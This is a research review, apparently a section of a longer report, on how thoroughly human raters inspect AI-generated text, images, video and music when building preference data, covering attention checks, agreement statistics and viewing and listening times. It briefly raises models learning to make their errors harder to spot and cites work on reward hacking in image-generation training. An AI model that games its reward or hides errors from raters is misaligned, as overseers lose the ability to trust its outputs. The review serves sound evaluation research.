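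Many projects include questions with an obvious answer to catch raters who aren't trying. During training for the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 9.4% of tasks had only one response related to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a science essay, the other responses might be about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. A rater who reads one line of each response will pass, so passing is very weak evidence of inspection, though failing is strong evidence that the rater wasn't looking.

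Other checks test whether raters read the text at all by telling them which answer to select. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, the researchers excluded one annotator who had passed these checks because that person agreed too little with the others about how comments portrayed immigrants.

Questions about the content are somewhat harder. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) asked code reviewers simple questions about each patch, such as the number of methods or the name of a new one. Of 119 people who had consented to the use of their data, 26 got at least five of the eight questions wrong. That is a high failure rate for easy questions, but a reviewer who got all eight right might still have missed a security hole. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences about advertising inside chatbot answers,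 required raters to identify which version placed the advertisement earlier and submit its text, which they could not do without finding the right sentence.

Even then, a rater can find a sentence without thinking about it. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a qualitative study, describes evaluators who skimmed and matched keywords, and who struggled to detect logical contradictions in fluent answers. Raters who skim for keywords can still pass most attention checks. A check is more informative when it resembles the defects that matter and is placed where raters tend to stop reading. De Langis and colleagues suggest comprehension questions about the later part of each response.

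### Errors against a trusted answer

When a researcher has a trusted answer, from a computer test or a careful expert, they can count the raters' mistakes directly. But the overall error rate can hide the mistakes that matter most. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that raters accept 40 of these along with 855 of the 900 good ones. They are right 91.5% of the time, and only 4.5% of what they accept is wrong. Yet their false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that they accept as right, is 40%. A rater who accepted every output without looking would still be right 90% of the time, with a false positive rate of 100%. It is also useful to compare the false positive rate before and after training, because it will rise if a model learns to make its errors harder to spot.

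A low false positive rate doesn't prove good inspection either, because a rater can get one by rejecting nearly everything. In a milder case, paid annotators checked GPT-4o's labels for the fact-checking dataset *M4FC* (2025). The researchers later verified the whole test set by hand and found that only 0.7% of the labels were wrong and that annotators had often flagged correct ones. A researcher therefore has to report both how often raters accept wrong items and how often they reject correct ones.

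Error rates show that raters were wrong, but not why. A rater may have accepted a faulty program after reading half of it, or after reading all of it without understanding it, and the two cases need different remedies. Measuring error rates also requires a trusted answer, which the outputs that are hardest to inspect tend to lack.

### A second look

If a verdict changes once the rater has more time or a better tool, the first inspection was probably inadequate. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) comes close to this test with four datasets of summaries. People had given each summary a single verdict on whether it was faithful to its source, and by the usual definition one unsupported sentence should fail the whole summary. The researchers then had five AI models check every sentence separately. All five flagged at least one sentence in common in 2% to 40% of the summaries that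 people had passed, depending on the dataset. A person checked a sample of 78 flagged sentences against the sources and confirmed 61 as errors.

A different person did the second inspection, and models were used to select what to inspect, so we can't use the 61 errors to estimate how often people wrongly pass summaries in general. The original raters also may not have missed these errors. In two of the datasets, the human verdicts followed the average quality of the sentences more closely than the quality of the worst one, whichever model did the checking. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression instead of verifying each sentence. But raters would produce the same pattern if they noticed small errors and still thought the summaries were good enough.

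A cleaner test would have the same rater judge the same output twice, the second time with help. It would also need a comparison group that judges twice without help, because people change their minds anyway. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (2024), Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri asked 62 listeners to rate how much they liked the same recordings in two sessions. The correlation between a listener's two sets of ratings averaged only 0.49. If a rater's verdict doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the rater may be unable to detect the defect even with help.

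### What agreement measures

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It flatters them, because two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If raters disagree on 30% of pairs when chance would give 50%, alpha is 0.4. The raters whose reading de Langis and colleagues tracked had an alpha of 0.25, so they disagreed three quarters as often as they would have by chance.

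For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs rather than from differences between raters or random noise. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend comparing a version that ignores constant differences in strictness between raters with a version that counts them. If the first is clearly larger, some raters are systematically harsher than others. This comparison can't detect a bias that all raters share, because both versions stay the same if every rater is too generous by the same amount.

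*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) distinguishes reliability, which is how consistent judgments are, from validity, which requires an external criterion. Alpha and the intraclass correlation measure reliability, but inspectability is a question of validity.

### Noise and shared blindness

Developers can raise reliability by averaging several raters. If a single rater's scores have reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

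kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single rater's reliability were 0.3, the average of nine raters' scores would have a reliability of (9 × 0.3) / (1 + 8 × 0.3) = 2.7 / 3.4, or about 0.79.

Averaging removes random slips but not errors that all the raters share, and the formula includes those errors in the reliable signal. Suppose the 0.3 consists of 0.2 from true quality and 0.1 from a shared error unrelated to true quality, such as a liking for polish. The other 0.7 is independent noise, which averaging divides by the number of raters.

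| Raters averaged | Reliability | Variation from true quality | From shared error | From noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 9 | 0.79 | 53% | 26% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 65% | 33% | 2% |

Averaging helps because true quality accounts for much more of the variation in the average score than in one rater's score. The average of a hundred raters' scores is almost perfectly reliable, yet a third of its variation is error, and adding more raters cannot reduce that share.

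If nine raters all miss the same defect and accept every output in the batch, they agree perfectly, but alpha is undefined because the disagreement expected by chance is zero. Cohen's kappa, a related measure for two raters, has the same problem. Two annotators checked 400 preferences for *PairPref* (2026) and marked all of them as still valid, so their agreement was 100% and their kappa was undefined. They may well have been right, but no agreement statistic could confirm it.

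Pairwise comparison is especially vulnerable to shared errors. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) works out when agreement among answers from AI models guarantees that the most popular answer is right. If the wrong votes always spread evenly over three answers, any answer with more than a third of the votes must be right. If only one wrong answer is possible, as in a choice between A and B, no level of agreement is enough.

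Unanimous raters can often be wrong. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, 37.9% of the examples that crowd workers unanimously labeled consistent were inconsistent according to both the original and the gold (reference) labels. Overall agreement among these workers was close to random, so some of the unanimity was probably luck. Shared error is easier to see among AI judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that three leading models with accuracies of 91% to 93% made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

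### Low agreement and taste

Low agreement doesn't prove poor inspection either. Bruder and colleagues had each listener rate every recording twice, which let them separate stable preferences from random noise. Private taste accounted for between 59% and 75% of the stable variation, depending on the style of singing or speech. The recordings were short and the listeners heard them properly, so there is little reason to attribute their disagreement to poor inspection.

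The average over all 62 listeners was still highly reliable, at 0.90 to 0.95. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging 62 ratings gives this result even when the reliability of a single rater is only about 0.13 to 0.23. A developer who sees only the average could easily mistake listeners with very different tastes for listeners who share a standard.

Repeated ratings separate taste from random error, but not from one rater's consistent failure to notice something. If a listener with poor headphones misses the same faint hiss in both sessions, the analysis will count the listener's ratings as personal taste. Having the listener rate again with better headphones would reveal the difference.

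## Which defects do people miss in images?

People see fine detail only in a small area around the point they are looking at, so they have to search an image for flaws, and searching takes time. This is true even though a still image should be the easiest kind of output to inspect, since it appears all at once and everyone knows how many fingers belong on a hand.

### How much a longer look helps

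*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) measured how viewing time affects people's judgments of whether an image is a real photograph or AI-generated. In 2024, 50,444 people made 749,828 of these judgments on a public website. The main phase used 149 photographs and 450 pictures of people that the researchers generated with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. After each participant's first five images, the site randomized how long it displayed the next ones.

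| Display time | Correct verdicts on generated images | Generated images on which people did no better than guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |
| Unlimited | 82% | 17% |

Most of the average gain came in the first ten seconds, but some pictures needed a longer search. For one of them, correct verdicts rose from 27% after one second to 70% after 20. Accuracy on real photographs rose from 72% after one second to 77% after five, then leveled off. People who had one second mistook 28% of the real photographs for generated images, so some of their correct verdicts on generated images were probably lucky guesses.

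Telling real pictures from generated ones is only a proxy for noticing defects while choosing between two images. Participants knew they were looking for signs of AI, and they could answer correctly because the lighting looked too cinematic, say, without finding anything a customer would object to. The images were also harder than usual. Kamali and colleagues picked them from over 3,000 because they didn't look artificial at first glance, and excluded from the analysis any that people identified more than 90% of the time. When they generated 482 new images from some of the same prompts without picking the best, the original images were more convincing than 84% of them. But image generators have improved since 2024. The effect of display time is a more reliable guide than the absolute percentages, because the site assigned the times at random.

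### Which flaws escape notice

Kamali and colleagues also classified the flaws in the 218 generated images that people had recognized as generated less than 80% of the time. Three kinds were common. Anatomical flaws include extra fingers and merged limbs, and stylistic flaws include waxy skin and the look of a film still. Functional flaws are objects that could not work or make no sense, such as a guitar with slack strings, a backpack strap that merges into a jacket, or garbled text on a shirt.

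People were slightly less accurate on images with functional flaws (64.1%) than on those with anatomical (65.0%) or stylistic (64.9%) flaws. The gap was wider after a one-second look, when accuracy was 55% for functional flaws, 59% for anatomical and 60% for stylistic. Accuracy was close to guessing, between 40% and 60%, for 32.8% of the images with functional flaws, compared with 21.4% of those with anatomical flaws and 22.4% of those with stylistic flaws. Many images had more than one kind of flaw, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each.

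For example, 84% of verdicts were correct for a picture of three students with malformed fingers, but only 54% were correct for a picture of a lopsided tennis racket with slack strings. Functional flaws often lie away from the main subject, and a person has to know something about the object to recognize them. Accuracy on these flaws also improved the most with extra time, by 18% between one second and unlimited viewing, compared with 11% for each of the other kinds.

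Participants' explanations follow the same pattern. Of 34,675 comments, 61% mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned functional flaws, but the researchers found functional flaws in 58.7% of the images they examined and anatomical flaws in 51.4%. This comparison is rough. An AI model sorted the comments, the comments covered a wider set of images, and someone who had spotted a sixth finger had no reason to mention other flaws.

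### Marking every defect

Finding every flaw in an image takes more work than deciding whether it looks artificial. In *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one trained annotator outlined the flaws in each image, then a second and a third each looked for any that had been missed. The researchers used three rounds to make the marking more complete, even though the annotators had instructions to inspect every image meticulously. The annotators marked 18,202 flaws in roughly 3,300 images, or five to six per image. Three other people rated a sample of the marks and were confident about most of them, so the later rounds probably did not just add imaginary flaws.

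Of the errors annotators marked, 56% were in edges and shapes, and only 4% were violations of common sense or physics. The marks alone don't show whether image generators rarely make the second kind of error or annotators rarely notice it.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, had 29 people click on the defects in 600 images and choose a reason for each. Each person spent about ten hours, or around a minute per image. The researchers discarded the work of six of the 29 for spending too little time, contradicting themselves on twelve images that were shown twice, or disagreeing too much with the majority. The last criterion is awkward in a study of defects, because it can exclude people who notice defects that most others miss.

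Annotation was slower still in an earlier project, *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023), where 27 annotators spent about 3,000 hours on 18,000 images. Three people examined each image, which works out to about 200 seconds per person per image. They marked flaws, picked out words in the prompt that the image didn't match, and gave four scores. They marked faces and hands more than necessary, and the researchers had to keep telling them to be less fussy. Together with the comments collected by Kamali and colleagues, this suggests that raters look at the people in an image first and at objects later, if at all.

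People do much better when the only question is whether an image has any defect. *AGIDefect-4K* (Sheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) asked at least four trained annotators this question about each image. They worked independently, and they saw the prompt so that they could tell a mistake from a deliberate style. Their initial agreement was 92.3%. The finished dataset contains 3,000 defective images and 1,000 flawless ones. If four people each labeled a random three quarters of the images defective, they would all agree on only about 32% of them.

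This is good evidence that careful people looking for defects usually find at least one if the image has any. It doesn't rule out defects that all four missed, and it gives little evidence of whether they would find a second or third defect in the same image. To outline the defects, Sheng and colleagues again required at least three annotators per image, followed by a three-person panel, because they expected individuals to overlook some defects and imagine others.

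Whether a yes-or-no check for defects is enough to choose between two images depends on how common defects are. Liang and colleagues found that only about 10% of the images in their source dataset were free of flaws. At that rate, both images are flawed in about 81% of random pairs, and a rater has to weigh one set of flaws against the other. Sheng and colleagues report defect rates of 4.5% to 15.2% for leading generators. If 10% of images are defective, both images are defective in only 1% of pairs and exactly one is defective in 18%, so a rater who checked whether each image had any defects would usually have enough information. *CSFlow* (2026) describes a small comparison in which people first checked images one at a time for visible errors, then judged which looked better only in pairs where both images had passed.

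### One quick choice for everything

Most image-preference datasets have no such check. For the dataset behind *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), raters weighed detail, text, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together and picked the image they preferred. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and all of them had passed a test based on the choices of professional artists. *HPSv3* gives timings for two example pairs. Raters averaged 9.6 seconds on one and 5.7 seconds on the other, and the fastest answered in under a second.

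Ma and colleagues trained their reward model partly on older datasets, and used newly rated pairs only when confidence in the majority choice exceeded 95%. This filter removes a lot of noise but may also remove evidence of defects. For example, if the prettier image has a mangled hand and half the raters notice it, the vote splits and the pair drops out. The pair would have stayed in if nobody had noticed, because the raters would have agreed.

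Raters choose faster in other collections. For *Finding the Subjective Truth*, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) collected over 2 million votes through mobile apps. A session of up to three choices took 12.5 seconds on average, so a choice could take as little as about four seconds. The generated images were 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but two images had to share a phone screen.

In the same project, the rankings of image generators depended on the question users were asked. Some users chose the image they preferred, and others judged coherence by choosing the one with "fewer odd or impossible-looking things". Sessions for both questions averaged 12.5 seconds. Of four generators, Stable Diffusion came last on preference and second on coherence, and DALL-E 3 did the reverse. People could apparently see some of the oddities in a few seconds, but gave them little weight when asked what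 they liked. An error had spoiled Stable Diffusion's images for 19 of the 282 prompts, which may explain part of its low preference score.

Even people with no time limit look at each image only briefly. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people as they made 1,800 choices. A choice took 11 seconds on average, but people spent only 2.3 seconds looking at the image they chose and 2.1 seconds looking at the other. Reading the prompt presumably took much of the rest.

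In that time, their eyes rested on about ten points in each image. Sharp vision covers roughly two degrees, or about 2 centimeters across at the study's viewing distance. Ten such patches add up to about 35 square centimeters, or 9% of a picture 20 centimeters square. People would still notice a missing arm in their peripheral vision, but perhaps not two fused fingers. Papadopoulos and colleagues had excluded pairs with severe flaws and did not analyze whether people looked at the flaws that remained, so the study does not measure how much people miss.

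Some projects make it easier for raters to inspect images. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts comparing paintings had to wait at least ten seconds before answering, and their median times ranged from 21 to 28 seconds per pair. The designers in *TASTE* (2026) could zoom in on either image before choosing between them. By contrast, viewers in *CSFlow* saw images at only 512 by 512 pixels. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), comparing two sets of eight images took 106 seconds on average, or less than seven seconds per image.

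| Source | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Mark flaws and misrepresented words, give four scores | About 200 seconds per image |
| Hu and colleagues | Mark defects and give reasons | About 60 seconds per image |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | Compare two paintings on several qualities | 21 to 28 seconds per pair |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Choose the preferred image | 11 seconds per pair |
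| Ma and colleagues | Choose the preferred image | 5.7 and 9.6 seconds, for two example pairs |
| Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen | Choose the preferred image | 12.5 seconds per session of up to three pairs |

The marking times include clicking and typing, so they overstate the difference in how long people looked. Even so, a minute per image gives people much more time to find a slack guitar string than a few seconds per pair.

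### What reward models learn from quick choices

Liang and colleagues compared their careful ratings with the scores of PickScore, a reward model trained on web users' choices between pairs of images. Across about 1,000 test images, PickScore's scores had a correlation of about 0.34 with ratings of how well an image matched its prompt, but only 0.01 to 0.03 with ratings of plausibility, meaning freedom from distorted bodies, impossible objects and similar flaws. Liang and colleagues' own model, trained on the marked images, reached 0.69 on plausibility. A model can therefore learn to detect such flaws if its training data records them.

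The web users may have noticed the flaws despite the near-zero correlation. Most of the images were flawed, so users often had to choose between two flawed images, and they may have cared more about getting the subject they asked for. PickScore also learned to compare images made from the same prompt, so its scores may not be comparable across prompts. That would weaken all of its correlations, but it wouldn't by itself explain the gap between 0.34 and 0.03.

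Larger datasets have not removed the problem. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of different models. They still say that preference data largely fails to capture properties that few votes reflect, such as whether every requested object is in the picture. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that existing reward models often score an image with clear structural flaws at least as high as a clean one.

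### Flaws in plain sight

Of the four ways inspection can fail, low coverage probably accounts for most missed defects in images. The rater chooses before looking closely at a flaw that is on the screen. The image and the prompt give the rater enough information to find most defects, and many defects are large enough to see. Sheng and colleagues found that over 85% of defective regions cover less than 5% of the image. But in an image 1,024 pixels square, a square patch covering 5% is about 229 pixels on each side, and one covering 0.5% is about 72. People can see either patch on a monitor if they look at it, though the smaller one may be too small to perceive on a phone.

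Lack of understanding explains fewer misses, mainly of functional flaws, and it may help explain why extra time stopped helping after 20 seconds in Kamali and colleagues' experiment. Raters can also lack information if they don't see the prompt. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen's app users answered the preference question without seeing it, so they couldn't have known that an object was missing.

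Deadlines are not the main reason for low coverage. The people in the eye-tracking study had no time limit and still chose after 11 seconds, probably because nobody had asked them to look for defects.

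## How well can raters judge motion, timing and continuity in video?

A rater who misses a flaw in an image can look again, but a flaw in a video may already be gone. At 24 frames per second, a sixth finger that appears for three frames is on screen for an eighth of a second. In the eye-tracking study of images, people rested their eyes on each point for about a quarter of a second, so a rater looking at the face may not look at the hand in time. The rater would then have to replay the clip to find the finger, without knowing there was a reason to.

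Comparing two videos is even harder. If the clips play side by side, the rater can look closely at only one at a time. If they play in turn, the rater compares the second with a memory of the first.

Some flaws in video show up only when a rater compares frames. If a character wears a green coat in the first scene and a blue one in the third, pausing on any one frame won't reveal the mistake. The rater has to remember the green coat, and so must have noticed its color before there was any reason to. A log showing that a rater played a whole clip is therefore weaker evidence of inspection than a log showing that a rater read a whole text.

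### Appearance and timing

Ji, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Animation2Code*, compared how well raters agreed about appearance and about timing. They showed five AI models short web animations and had the models write code to reproduce them. Then 65 people recruited online judged 600 pairs of these attempts, three or four people per pair, on how closely each attempt matched the original. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 for appearance and 0.73 for timing and motion. Raters therefore disagreed about appearance 19% as often as chance would predict, and about timing 27% as often.

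The real gap may be wider, because the alpha figures exclude ties, which made up 9.3% of the results for timing and 6.0% for appearance. The conditions were also favorable, since the animations lasted only two to eight seconds and raters had an original for comparison. People who rate generated videos usually have only a written prompt.

But lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean that raters saw less. All five models reproduced motion poorly, and two attempts that get the motion wrong in different ways are hard to rank even for someone who sees both perfectly. Ji and colleagues mention both explanations.

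Raters' overall verdicts correlated more strongly with their judgments of appearance (0.82) than of timing (0.73), so a reward model trained on those verdicts would probably learn less about timing. Part of the difference between the correlations may be noise, because inconsistent ratings correlate less with other ratings.

In *TempoControl*, Schiber, Lindenbaum and Schwartz (2025) asked 50 computer science graduate students to judge the timing of videos separately from their looks. Each student saw 16 pairs of videos made from prompts such as "A dog appears in the third second", and chose which video in each pair had more accurate timing and which looked better. Although told to answer "same" sparingly, the students did so for 21.55% of the questions about timing and 11.35% of those about looks. Several said afterwards that differences of one to two seconds, or 20% to 40% of a five-second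 clip, were hard to judge.

Schiber and colleagues attribute the "same" answers about timing to the difficulty of perceiving small differences. Some of the pairs may also have been equally good or bad. The students also said they didn't know exactly when the object was supposed to appear. A person can see a dog walk in and still not know whether that happened in the third second or the fourth. An on-screen clock and a stated target time would supply the missing information. The students judged the timing of objects' appearances but not of movements such as a leap, which only software checked.

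### Keeping only the pairs people can judge

Researchers who build video datasets often leave out hard judgments. In *UVE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a test for AI judges from clips of about five seconds. They compared pairs of clips themselves on 15 aspects of quality and kept only the pairs they could judge confidently, which left 4,042 labels. Three other people then judged a sample of the remaining pairs, and agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.803. Like alpha, this measure corrects for chance.

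Discarding hard pairs can raise measured agreement even though the raters see no more than before. Suppose two raters choose between A and B, so that they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance. They actually agree on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones. If 40% of the pairs are hard, they agree on 79% of all pairs, for a kappa of 0.58. If the researcher discards the hard pairs, agreement rises to 95% and kappa to 0.90.

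Interpreting the kappa of 0.803 therefore requires knowing how many pairs Wang and colleagues discarded. Suppose raters would have agreed on the discarded pairs only at chance level. Kappa for the full set would then be about 0.72 if a tenth of all pairs were discarded, and about 0.40 if half were.

Discarding unclear pairs from a test is reasonable because a doubtful label can penalize an AI judge that is right. But the test then measures how well AI judges detect differences that people find clear. The same rule would do more harm in training data. Like the 95% confidence filter on image preferences, it could remove most comparisons that involve a hard-to-judge flaw, leaving the reward model with little data from which to learn to penalize that flaw.

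Some aspects were still difficult to judge among the pairs that remained. Three people judged 50 pairs for each aspect, and their answers matched the labels 92.0% of the time for technical quality (noise, blur and distortion). The lowest figure was 78.7%, for motion naturalness, which includes whether movements obey the laws of physics. Other aspects that unfold over time were easier to judge, with 92.0% for flickering and 90.0% for whether people and backgrounds kept the same appearance. Flicker may be easier because it often repeats, which gives viewers several chances to see it. These figures measure agreement with the original labels, so they can't reveal flaws that everyone overlooked.

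### Obvious flaws and intuitive questions

In *GeneVA*, Kang, Silva and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to mark flaws in 16,356 generated videos, which averaged about three seconds. Workers had to watch each video to the end before marking flaws. They could then move back and forth along the timeline and draw boxes around flaws. The researchers capped reports at five per video because they wanted flaws that a typical user would notice and did not want workers to scrutinize the videos too closely.

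Workers reported only about one flaw per video, so the cap probably made little difference. The annotators of still images, who were told to inspect them meticulously, found five or six flaws in each over three rounds. The generators and definitions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many videos contained flaws that nobody marked. Kang and colleagues also trained an automatic flaw detector on the marks, so any flaw the workers did not mark would have trained the detector to treat that area as clean.

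Essentially one worker marked each video, so the dataset can't show how much workers agree. If several people had marked each video, focusing on obvious flaws would probably have raised their agreement, because people are more likely to notice the same obvious flaws than the same subtle ones.

The workers also rated each video's quality, and these ratings correlated only weakly (−0.26) with the share of the video inside the boxes they had drawn around flaws. The marked area therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation in ratings. Workers had noticed these flaws, so missing them can't explain the weak correlation. They may not have minded the flaws much, but area is also a crude measure of severity, since a melted face can be a worse flaw than a blurry sky and still take up less of the screen.

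*LoCoT2V-Bench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 video generators on long prompts with several scenes, and three experienced annotators scored 5% of the results. The annotators judged whether characters and backgrounds stayed consistent, but they were not asked to judge warping error, which reveals flicker by measuring mismatches between consecutive frames. Zheng and colleagues considered the questions they did ask "more intuitive and reliable" for people. Warping error still makes up a third of the benchmark's score for temporal quality, and there are no human judgments to check that third against. The annotators might have been able to answer a simpler question about visible flicker. People judged flicker well in *UVE*, although that test included only pairs its makers had found clear.

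The benchmark's automatic scores correlated at 0.71 with people's ratings of visual quality, but only at 0.47 with their ratings of character consistency, which depend more on memory. People may have judged consistency less reliably, or the automatic measure of consistency may have been worse.

People who were asked to rate background consistency may have judged the whole picture instead. The automatic score for background consistency had a correlation of 0.53 with their ratings when it used whole frames, but only 0.19 when the researchers masked out the characters. The drop could also have occurred because the image model behind the score handles masked frames badly.

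### Minutes of work for seconds of video

Judging how well a short video tells a story can take much longer than watching it. *NarrLV* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts that describe up to six successive states or events, such as a person who reads on a bench, puts the book away and stands up. For each of 600 pairs of videos, three trained graduate researchers compared how well the videos showed the opening scene and objects, the events, and the transitions between events. They had a written breakdown of what the prompt required and took about three to six minutes per video. The clips lasted no more than 12 seconds, so judging one took at least 15 times as long as playing it.

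Even so, all three annotators gave the same answer to only a third of the 1,800 questions, and all three gave different answers to 12%. Three people guessing at random among three options would all agree 11% of the time and all differ 22% of the time. The annotators agreed much more often than that, but they still often disagreed after spending several minutes on a few seconds of video.

Feng and colleagues dropped the questions that received three different answers. They used the rest to test an automatic metric and reported its accuracy separately for unanimous answers and two-to-one majorities.

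| What annotators compared | All three agreed | Two agreed | All differed (dropped) | Metric's accuracy when all agreed | Metric's accuracy when two agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and objects | 158 | 361 | 81 | 81% | 63% |
| Events | 226 | 305 | 69 | 80% | 67% |
| Transitions | 218 | 309 | 73 | 79% | 67% |

For events, the metric was right 80% of the time on unanimous answers, but 73% when majority answers were included. A researcher who kept only unanimous answers would discard most of the data and report the higher figure. The metric may handle difficult videos badly, but the majority of a divided panel is also more likely to be wrong, so either could explain the lower accuracy on majority answers. Publishing both figures at least lets readers see how much the result depends on which cases the researchers keep.

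### Impossible physics, replay and longer clips

None of these six studies measured how clip length affects the share of flaws that people detect. A direct test would be to plant the same flaw, such as a cup that passes through a table, in clips of 5, 15 and 60 seconds and count how many raters notice it. Feng and colleagues compared 10-second and 60-second videos from one generator, but only with their automatic metric, whose average rose slightly from 0.57 to 0.59. The AI model behind that metric processes two frames per second, so a flaw that lasts an eighth of a second would fall between those frames about three quarters of the time.

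The evidence on physics and replay is also indirect. The low figure for motion naturalness in *UVE* suggests that people find implausible movement hard to judge, but none of these studies inserted physics violations and counted how many the raters missed. *GeneVA* let workers step through the timeline but had no comparison group without that control, so its effect on detection is unknown. None of the six studies tested slow motion.

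Developers already use preference training for generators that make longer videos. Zheng and colleagues say they trained LongCat-Video, which can produce videos lasting minutes, using RLHF with several rewards. They don't report the length of the clips used for those rewards, and they didn't test how clip length affects what a model learns from such training.

Two one-minute clips take two minutes to play once. In the 2017 experiments with robots and games, rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. If the same held for the careful work in *NarrLV*, a one-minute video would take at least 15 minutes to judge. This is a loose extrapolation, because the annotators spent part of their time reading the prompt and answering three questions. A developer could save time by having raters compare short excerpts. Raters could then replay each movement as often as they liked, but a rater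 who saw only the third scene could not tell that a blue coat had been green earlier.

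## Do raters listen to the whole of an audio clip?

Raters who are free to stop an audio clip usually judge it before it ends. A reader can glance at the last paragraph of an answer and a viewer can study a paused video frame, but a listener hears a recording only while it plays, so hearing a three-minute song takes three minutes, or somewhat less at a higher speed. This also makes it easier to measure how much of a clip raters heard than how much of a text they read, because a web page can record when each clip starts and stops playing, while researchers studying text need eye trackers or blurred words.

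### Listening times in CMI-Pref

In *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026), 31 annotators made 4,027 comparisons between pieces of AI-generated music. The dataset, CMI-Pref, covers 23 generators, and some prompts included lyrics or a reference recording. For each pair, the annotator chose the more musical piece and the one that better followed the prompt, gave each choice a confidence score from 1 to 5, and wrote a short explanation.

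The clips averaged 69.4 seconds, with a median of 30. Annotators listened to each clip for an average of 22.8 seconds, with a median of 13.5. They seem to have heard about a third of each clip, based on the averages, or 45%, based on the medians. Both ratios are rough because the clip lengths include each of the 6,458 clips once, while the 8,046 listening times include a clip every time it appeared in a comparison. If short clips appeared more often than long ones, annotators heard a larger share than the ratio of the averages.

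Listening time also includes replays. An annotator who plays the first ten seconds three times has a listening time of thirty seconds but has heard only ten seconds of music. Ma and colleagues plotted listening time against clip length, and most points fell below the line for full playback, so annotators made most judgments before the clip had ended.

The correlation between clip length and listening time was only 0.279, so length accounted for about 8% of the variation. In the extreme case where length had no effect, a rater who listened to every clip for 20 seconds would hear two thirds of a 30-second clip but only a ninth of a three-minute song.

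### Do listeners adapt to difficulty?

Ma and colleagues conclude that annotators adapted their effort to the difficulty of each pair. This is plausible, because people can often tell within seconds that one recording is badly distorted and the other is not. Annotators also felt fairly sure of many choices, with confidence scores for musicality above 3 on 306 of the 500 test pairs.

But a low correlation with length doesn't show that listening time followed difficulty. Bored or hurried annotators would also stop long clips early. Ma and colleagues could check their explanation against the confidence scores they already have. If annotators adapted to difficulty, they should have listened longer before choices they felt less sure about. Disagreement between annotators would be a more independent measure of difficulty. Two or more annotators judged 492 of the pairs, and if the explanation is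 right, they should have listened longer to the pairs they disagreed on.

Even if both checks came out as expected, annotators could still have missed a lot, because they can adapt only to how hard the choice seems. Suppose song A sounds much better than song B for the first 15 seconds but turns into noise after two minutes. The choice seems easy, so the annotator stops early and picks A. To measure such mistakes, researchers could let annotators judge a pair as usual, then play them the rest of both clips and ask again. They could also insert the same burst of noise after 5 seconds in some clips and after 50 seconds in others, and compare how often annotators penalize it.

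The instructions for CMI-Pref told annotators to consider whether a piece was coherent and developed over time, which is hard to judge early in a clip. A sample comment in the guidelines cites unstable rhythm 20 seconds in as a flaw. In half of the records, the annotator listened for 13.5 seconds or less, too short a time to reach that point without skipping ahead. Checking a clip against its prompt can also require hearing all of it. If the prompt specifies a saxophone, an annotator may hear one in the first five seconds, but can't be sure it is missing until the clip ends.

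### What Music Arena records

*Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website of the same name where people type a prompt, listen to music from two generators and vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site records when a user plays or pauses each track and how long they listen in total, but not whether they jump to another point in the track. Someone who listens for 20 seconds may therefore have heard the opening, or a few seconds each from the beginning, middle and end.

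Users can vote once they have played four seconds of each track. That is 13% of a 30-second clip and about 2% of a three-minute song. The site hides the length of each track so that it won't influence the vote.

Kim and colleagues published the full log of one vote, on a request for a Celtic punk song. By its timestamps, the user played about 49 seconds of a 192-second song and all of a 30-second clip. The user voted for the long song, praised its quality "overall" after hearing at most about a quarter of it, and complained that the other clip was shorter. Hiding a clip's length evidently doesn't work once a listener reaches the end. This vote was a demonstration, so it isn't evidence of how people typically use the site, but similar logs could be used to measure how much of each clip users play before voting.

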